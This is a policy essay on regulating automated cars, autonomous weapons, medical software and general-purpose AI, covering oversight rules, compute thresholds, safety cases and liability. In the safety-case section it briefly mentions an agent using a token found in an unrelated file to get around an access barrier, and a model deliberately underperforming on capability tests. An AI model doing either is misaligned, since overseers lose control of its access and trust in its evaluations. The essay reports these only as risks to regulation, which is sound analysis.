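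NHTSA wants to extend the deadline to 2031. Most new cars already have some form of emergency braking because 20 carmakers promised to fit it, but their pledge only required certain minimum speed reductions. A delay would matter most for crashes at high speed or in the dark. Its effects would also last well beyond 2031, because people keep cars for a long time. Electronic stability control first appeared in American cars in the 1995 model year and was standard by 2017, yet Mueller does not expect 95% of vehicles on the road to have it before the 2030s.

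In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle. Ford allowed drivers to use BlueCruise at up to 80 mph, but the right maximum would depend on which of the system's abilities it was based on. The cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, which suggests a maximum of 65. Safety organisations had tested emergency braking against stationary vehicles only up to about 50 mph, which suggests a lower maximum.

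The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring that could tell a glance at the road from a glance at a phone held in the same line of sight, and add up short distractions over time. It proposed requiring cars to record when automation was on and which alerts it gave, so that investigators could more easily work out who or what had failed.

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. In the same letters, it closed three recommendations from 2017 about data on automated driving and classified the response to them as unacceptable. Carmakers could also ignore the speed limits, since the NTSB asked for them only as guidelines.

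American rules for Level 4 cars vary by state. Mueller counts 36 states, plus the District of Columbia, with specific rules on testing or deploying highly automated vehicles. States that allow a car to drive without a licensed driver inside generally require it to be able to bring itself to a safe stop. Many states forbid local governments from adding their own requirements.

IIHS has urged NHTSA to make companies report their mileage every month, because a regulator cannot calculate a crash rate without it. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Using that data, IIHS researchers found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to the company's estimate of 82%.

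Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves more responsibility from the person to the company. To count as self-driving, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. The government must also write safety principles designed to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

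Under the Act, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding that the car commits while driving itself. But the user-in-charge must take over when the car signals them to, and becomes responsible again once a transition period has ended. The car has to give them enough time to take over, and deal safely with a user-in-charge who does not respond. In 2025, the government planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will apply the standard.

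A car like the Fords in the BlueCruise crashes would not qualify as self-driving in Britain because its driver must watch the road, so the driver would remain responsible, as in the United States. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking such a car can drive itself.

### Weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

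An autonomous weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Before the military fields a new one, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive gives no maximum error rate and leaves senior officials to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. It requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A weapon that never fired would avoid hitting the wrong target, but it would not meet this requirement because it would also fail to stop an incoming missile.

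The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this does not require manual control or a human in the loop, because a person may assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The person's main task may therefore be to predict what the weapon will do before activating it. To make this possible, the directive requires training in the weapon's limitations, as well as controls that trained operators can readily understand.

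Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. Some defensive weapons that an operator supervises are exempt from these approvals, including those that protect staffed bases from sudden or massed attacks. An air-defence system like the Patriot appears to be exempt when it fires automatically at missiles. The rules on testing and training would still apply, but supervision can achieve little in a minute, as the case of the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado shows.

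The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, though Congress must be told. The directive does not cover mines, which other rules govern.

The directive applies less clearly to software such as Maven, which helps people choose targets but does not fire anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system would require a new definition of autonomous weapons. A broader definition could extend the directive's testing requirements to the software and data used to plan strikes like the one on Minab.

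The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum dates from 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. It was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

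The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI. It also instructs agencies to ensure that no company can block, weaken or significantly change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives control to the people who answer for the results, but it leaves a supplier such as Anthropic less room to enforce limits on a model it thinks is not reliable enough.

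International rules are at a much earlier stage. A group of government experts had been working under a United Nations (2025) mandate to agree by consensus on the elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance what kind it would be. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wanted governments to launch negotiations on a new protocol at their November 2026 conference.

On 21 November, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft a text. They had not decided whether the rules would be legally binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). For now, the decision places no new requirements on weapons or their operators.

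### Medicine

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, and makers of this software must provide evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. But a 2016 law exempts certain software that advises clinicians. The FDA explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026.

To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

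The exemption therefore depends more on the clinician's ability to check the advice than on how often the advice is right. If software meets the conditions, the FDA does not test its accuracy before clinicians use it. The clinician is usually responsible for the treatment decision, although the software's maker or the hospital may also be liable.

A clinician who can review advice may still make a poor decision, as the handling of red alerts at Penda Health showed. In an emergency, a clinician may not have time to review the reasoning at all, and the FDA considers this when deciding whether software qualifies.

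The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under the 2026 revision, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add poor options to keep their exemption, but clinicians may be more likely to accept the recommendation without thinking.

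The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly. Whether a consumer chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A patient using a chatbot may have nobody to review its advice.

### How freezing software preserves a fault

If a regulator approves one version of a product, significant changes may need its approval too. This prevents a company from replacing tested software with something worse. But it can also leave a known fault in place while the company waits for permission to fix it.

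Suppose an approved scan reader handles 1,000 urgent cases a month and misses six. Engineers find a fix that would reduce this to two. If approval takes five months, the old version will miss 20 cases that the new one would have caught.

The FDA can reduce this delay by approving a plan for future updates, called a predetermined change control plan. In it, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave the FDA clear authority for these plans in December 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance on AI software two years later.

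If the scan reader's maker needs only a month to test the fix under such a plan, the delay results in four missed patients instead of 20. But a faster update is also more likely to introduce a new fault. If one update in 20 causes 30 extra misses a month for two months before anyone notices, that adds an average of three misses per update, for a total of seven.

| Fault to be fixed | Extra misses with a five-month review | Extra misses with a pre-approved plan |
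|---|---|---|
| Causes 4 misses a month | 20 | 7 |
| Causes 1 miss every two months | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The plan is better for the serious fault, while the longer review is better for the minor one, assuming the review catches every bad update. A plan also helps only with changes the maker anticipated, so a fault nobody expected may need a full review just when a quick fix would be most valuable.

Rules in other fields deal with the same problem differently. Directive 3000.09 requires that engineers be able to reprogram weapons quickly, but it also requires new tests to make sure that changes have not weakened critical safety features. Officials must review a weapon again if a change takes it well outside what they originally approved.

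A rule that applies only to new products can also leave a fault in existing ones. The NTSB asked Ford to change BlueCruise in new vehicles so that drivers could not use it with emergency braking switched off. Ford could fully follow that recommendation without changing the cars it had already sold.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets general requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for emergency medical triage and many systems used in areas such as employment and education. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and carmakers mostly follow separate vehicle rules.

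Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

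Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The developer must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act sets no minimum figure, which would be hard to do for systems as different as a triage tool and a recruitment filter. A triage tool could have high overall accuracy and still miss many emergencies, so a hospital would need to know which errors the figure covers.

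Developers are responsible for the design and the stated accuracy, while the organisations that use the systems are responsible for how they arrange oversight. The Act doesn't make the individual overseer liable, but an employer might still blame that person for a missed error. A stop button offers little protection if people seldom notice when to press it, as in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts.

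These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, then backed fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also does not freeze software completely. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. This works much like the FDA's pre-approved plans.

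### What a compute threshold measures

Some rules for general-purpose models apply only when a developer has used more than a certain amount of computing in training, measured in floating-point operations (single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers). Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ of these operations. A California law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

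For most language models, a simple formula gives a rough estimate:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU threshold.

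A threshold like this is useful because developers can estimate total training compute before there is a model to test, and because more compute has generally produced more capable models. Developers of models above the EU threshold must evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties mainly concern what a powerful model might do if it were misused or had the wrong aims.

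Training compute is a very poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models with nearly the same amount, about 2.3 × 10²² operations each, so no one could have told from the operation counts which models lacked the filtered-out biology.

The count also does not measure whether a model admits ignorance, what tools it has or what it can delete. A company could put a model well below the threshold in charge of a hospital's appointment system and give it permission to erase records. The model's training compute would not trigger the EU's rules on systemic risk, even if the model made frequent mistakes. Better training methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time as a guide even to general capability.

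### Responsibility without the ability to intervene

The table compares the main rules. "Answers for a failure" refers to how responsibility is usually divided, though a court could divide it differently in a particular case.

| System | Required of the machine | Required of the person | Answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car, Level 2 | Emergency braking standard from 2029, or 2031 if NHTSA gets its delay | Watch the road constantly | Mainly the driver |
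| UK self-driving car | As safe as a careful and competent driver | Take over on demand, if there is a user-in-charge | The authorised company while the car drives itself |
| US autonomous weapon | Work as intended in realistic tests | Exercise appropriate judgement | Commanders and operators |
| US decision-support software exempt from FDA rules | No accuracy test by the FDA | Review the advice independently | Mainly the clinician |
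| EU high-risk system | Appropriate, declared accuracy | Oversee, override and stop it | The developer and the organisation using it |
| EU model above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation for severe risks, with no standard for particular jobs | No general duty for individual users | The developer, for its duties under the Act |

In several of these cases, someone who has little chance to prevent the harm can be held responsible for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

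A Level 2 driver may have time to act, as in San Antonio, but the rules rely on drivers staying alert through long periods when nothing happens. Drivers are worse off if they depend on a warning that comes too late, as in Philadelphia.

The Patriot crew had little time and little independent information. A commander who approves a strike from an outdated database may have more time but no sign that anything is wrong. A clinician can overrule software but may not be able to check its reasoning while a patient is struggling to breathe.

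Britain's rules for self-driving cars protect the person better because the company remains responsible while the car is driving itself. The difficulty comes at the handover, because if the transition period ends before the user-in-charge understands the situation, they become responsible for a car they are not yet ready to drive.

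## Setting minimum competence and maximum permissions

A regulator can narrow this gap between responsibility and control by deciding what a system must be able to do, and who or what takes over when it can't, before deciding who answers for the result. This takes five steps:

1. Name the task and the fallback.
2. Set a minimum competence for the task.
3. Set a maximum reach that the evidence so far justifies.
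4. Test the limited system in the form people will use.
5. Widen or withdraw permission as results come in.

In the expected-harm formula, setting a minimum competence lowers e, the chance of an error, and setting maximum permissions lowers h and M, the damage from errors and misdirected actions. A regulator who sets only the minimum may give too many permissions to a skilful system with the wrong aims, while one who sets only the maximum may approve a system that can do little damage itself but fails to help people in an emergency.

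### Moving a triage assistant from nurses to patients

Suppose a health service that runs a telephone advice line wants an AI assistant to advise its nurses, and later to advise patients directly. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Advising nurses | Advising patients |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate the urgency of a call from the nurse's notes | Question the patient and rate the urgency |
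| Fallback | The nurse on the call | The nurse line by day, the patient's own judgement at night |
| Minimum competence | Nurses miss no more emergencies with it than without it | It misses fewer than 5% of emergencies and sends at most 15% of minor cases to hospital |
| Maximum reach | It can show advice but cannot end a call | It can advise 1,000 patients a week |
| Test | Nurses use it on a random half of calls | Patients use it while nurses check its advice |
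| Reason to withdraw | Nurses miss more emergencies with it | It misses seven or more emergencies in four weeks |

The 5% limit matches the rate at which the service's nurses miss emergencies without help. The limit on minor cases prevents a developer from passing the test with a system that sends everyone to hospital.

Success with nurses is weak evidence that the assistant will work with patients. A nurse knows to write down how fast a caller is breathing, but a patient may not mention breathlessness. Many people in Bean and colleagues' experiment similarly left out important details.

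The service therefore runs a second trial, in which a nurse checks every recommendation before the patient receives it. Researchers record the assistant's original advice and compare it with hospital records for the following week. About 3% of patients have an emergency, so a trial of 10,000 patients includes about 300 emergencies. The assistant misses six of them, or 2%. The researchers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3.9%, so the assistant passes.

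If that upper limit had been 8%, the assistant would have failed the daytime standard. But if patients on their own at night miss 30% of emergencies, the regulator could still reasonably approve it for the hours when no nurse is available.

The cap of 1,000 patients a week limits the damage from faults that the trial did not reveal. If a bad update caused the assistant to miss 30% of emergencies, it would miss about nine before a weekly review could catch the problem. With 50,000 patients a week, it would miss about 450.

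The rule for withdrawal has to tolerate some bad luck. The assistant handles about 120 emergencies in four weeks. If it still misses 2% of them, the chance of seven or more misses is only about 1%. If its true miss rate has risen to 10%, the chance is about 95%. After several good reviews, the regulator could raise the cap to 5,000 patients a week, which would also produce evidence five times as fast.

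Withdrawing permission works only if the fallback still exists. If the service has dismissed most of its nurses by the time the assistant fails, the regulator can only leave a bad assistant in place or let calls go unanswered. The regulator should therefore require the service, as a condition of permission, to keep enough trained nurses to take the calls back.

### How much evidence is enough

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

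(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Sixty emergencies without a miss would therefore show that the triage assistant misses fewer than about 5% of emergencies. Testing for road deaths requires much larger numbers. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock used the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that an automated car's rate is no higher, a company would have to drive it 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

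Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes more driving still. The last column gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event to match the human rate | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
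| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |

A driverless car that caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would still probably fail the 275-million-mile test, because it would have about a 78% chance of at least one death over that distance. A single death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles. Waymo's safety analysis covers 271 million driverless miles, just short of 275 million.

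Showing that a harm is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as much testing. To show that an AI agent causes a disaster less than once in 10 billion tasks, a developer would need about 30 billion tasks without one, and a major update could make much of that record irrelevant. Testers can instead count more common events, such as injuries or near misses, but these are informative only if they have the same causes as the rare harm.

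A clean record isn't enough evidence about the rarest and worst harms to justify giving an AI system broad permissions. Kalra and Paddock recommended starting with pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability. Regulators would then review the results on a schedule and adjust the safety requirements.

### Safety cases

When testing alone can't show whether a system is safe, a developer can combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case contains claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power already write safety cases, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI.

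Some claims state that a system cannot cause a certain harm, while others state that it performs well enough. The triage assistant would need both:

| | The system cannot cause the harm | The system performs well enough |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant cannot cancel an ambulance | The assistant misses fewer than 5% of emergencies |
| Evidence | It has no access to the dispatch system | It missed six of 300 in the trial |
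| Argument | Nothing it writes can reach the dispatch system | Future patients will resemble those in the trial |
| What could undermine it | Someone connects the two systems | The model or the patients change |

Developers can also base an inability claim on lack of skill, for example by arguing that a model is too weak to break into a hospital's network. Making the model more capable would strengthen the claim about missed emergencies but weaken this one. The claim about ambulances would be less affected, because it depends on what the model can access. Even so, a skilful agent might find a way around the barrier, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file.

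Lack of skill is also hard to prove. A model may fail a test of dangerous abilities because the testers used poor prompts or because it deliberately underperformed.

Performance claims that rest on a comparison can mislead because the baseline may itself be poor. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare AI with people or older systems that nobody ever formally certified. For example, a finding that an AI system is no worse at triage than a hospital's nurses is reassuring only if those nurses are good at triage.

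### Who should pay when the system fails

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) illustrates the concept with several well-known accidents. During the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, partly because their instruments gave misleading readings of the water level. Early news coverage nevertheless concentrated on human error. After Uber's crash in Tempe, the local police chief quickly suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

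Certification can make the problem worse. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot can't understand the situation in that time, that counts as the pilot's failure alone. A regulator who tests the person and machine together would catch this kind of failure.

People sometimes blame the machine rather than its operator. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, journalists blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the software before the story became widely known.

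Experiments on blame give mixed results. In *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), 780 people read about an AI triage system whose error led to a patient's death. They blamed the nurse about equally whether she had to approve each decision or could only step in when necessary. When the system was badly designed, they blamed the hospital's board and IT staff more but the nurse no less. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found instead that blaming one agent reduced the blame people put on the other. Both studies measured people's judgments of invented scenarios, so they don't show how courts would decide such cases.

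The lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* raised the question of how to divide responsibility for a crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

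In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

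The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot where the crash happened, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The block is a limit on the operating domain, the camera would have made the fallback more reliable, and the braking is a skill. According to Marquette University Law School, Autopilot gave McGee no alert and emergency braking did not activate.

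In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue that these features were not standard in 2019. They also argue that braking for hazards outside the lane could have caused false alarms, and that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. They rely in addition on a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over Autopilot, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it.

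The groups call such verdicts an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needed the three features, not that every car did, so Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance. It would be a serious loss if carmakers left out emergency braking for this reason, since it has prevented many crashes. Leaving out partial automation would matter less, because researchers have found little clear evidence that it makes cars safer.

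Tesla's advertising of Autopilot strengthens the case against it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Electrek argues that punitive damages finally make it costly for Tesla to oversell its systems. It opposes capping punitive damages at three times compensation, which would reduce them in this case to about $128 million.

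Most such cases never reach a verdict. In September 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a driver who died when his Model S hit a fire truck, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). The judge had found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading. Because the terms are confidential, other companies can learn little from the settlement about what they must change.

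The main argument for making developers liable is that they know the most about a system's weaknesses and can correct a fault in every copy. They can also spread the cost of rare accidents across all their customers. But juries may judge an old design by later standards, and developers cannot foresee every use.

Operators, the organisations that use a system, choose its permissions, updates and supervisors. A hospital that gives one nurse 200 alerts an hour creates a danger the developer may not know about. But a small clinic cannot inspect a model's training, so it should not have to pay for faults that only the developer could have found.

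Users often have the last chance to prevent harm, and someone who expects to be held liable for recklessness may take more care. McGee, for example, could have stopped the car or left the phone on the floor. Liability helps much less when a user has only a second to react or no sign that anything is wrong. *Don't blame me* (2026) recommends designing oversight so that people have the knowledge and influence that moral responsibility requires.

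It makes sense to hold each party responsible for what it could reasonably have changed. In the triage example, the developer would pay if the assistant missed more emergencies than the developer had stated. The health service would pay if it ignored the cap or dismissed the nurses. A nurse would be liable only for disregarding a warning she had the time and information to assess, and a patient would not be liable for leaving out a symptom nobody asked about.

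### Objections to competence requirements

Benchmark results can be misleading. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) note that an automated car could meet every federal safety standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall", because the standards did not cover automated driving. Even a test that covers the right task can give the wrong result. In an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time when it answered in free text. Regulators can reduce the problem by testing the deployed system with real users, keeping some test cases secret, and checking what later happens to patients. Patient outcomes are harder to game than benchmarks, but take longer to collect.

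Minimum standards also favour large firms, because a trial costs about the same whatever the size of the company. If a trial of 10,000 patients costs $500,000, a firm with a million patients pays 50 cents per patient, while a firm with 20,000 pays $25. Regulators could ask for less evidence when a system serves few patients, and governments could pay for shared tests. Some small firms would probably still leave the market, including some with good products.

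Updates can make the evidence out of date. Lee and colleagues warn that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. A health service could insist on a fixed version, though this would also preserve its faults. Before switching, it could run the new version on the 300 recorded emergencies and have doctors review every case where the advice differs. But if the new version asks different questions, the recordings won't contain the patients' answers. The service would then have to run another trial with a few patients, with nurses checking the new version's advice.

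A competence requirement could also speed up the development of dangerous systems. If the cheapest way to miss fewer than 5% of emergencies is to use a frontier model, the rule increases demand for models that may also be good at hacking or deception. One triage standard would hardly affect that demand, but similar rules across medicine, transport and finance might.

Regulators can limit this effect by testing competence at the task rather than general ability. A narrow tool could then qualify. In one trial, the symptom checker Ada improved people's triage decisions, while ChatGPT did not. Regulators could also let a service meet the standard by hiring more nurses instead of buying a stronger model. If only a frontier model can meet the standard, the regulator has to weigh the emergencies the model would catch against the risk of encouraging systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe.
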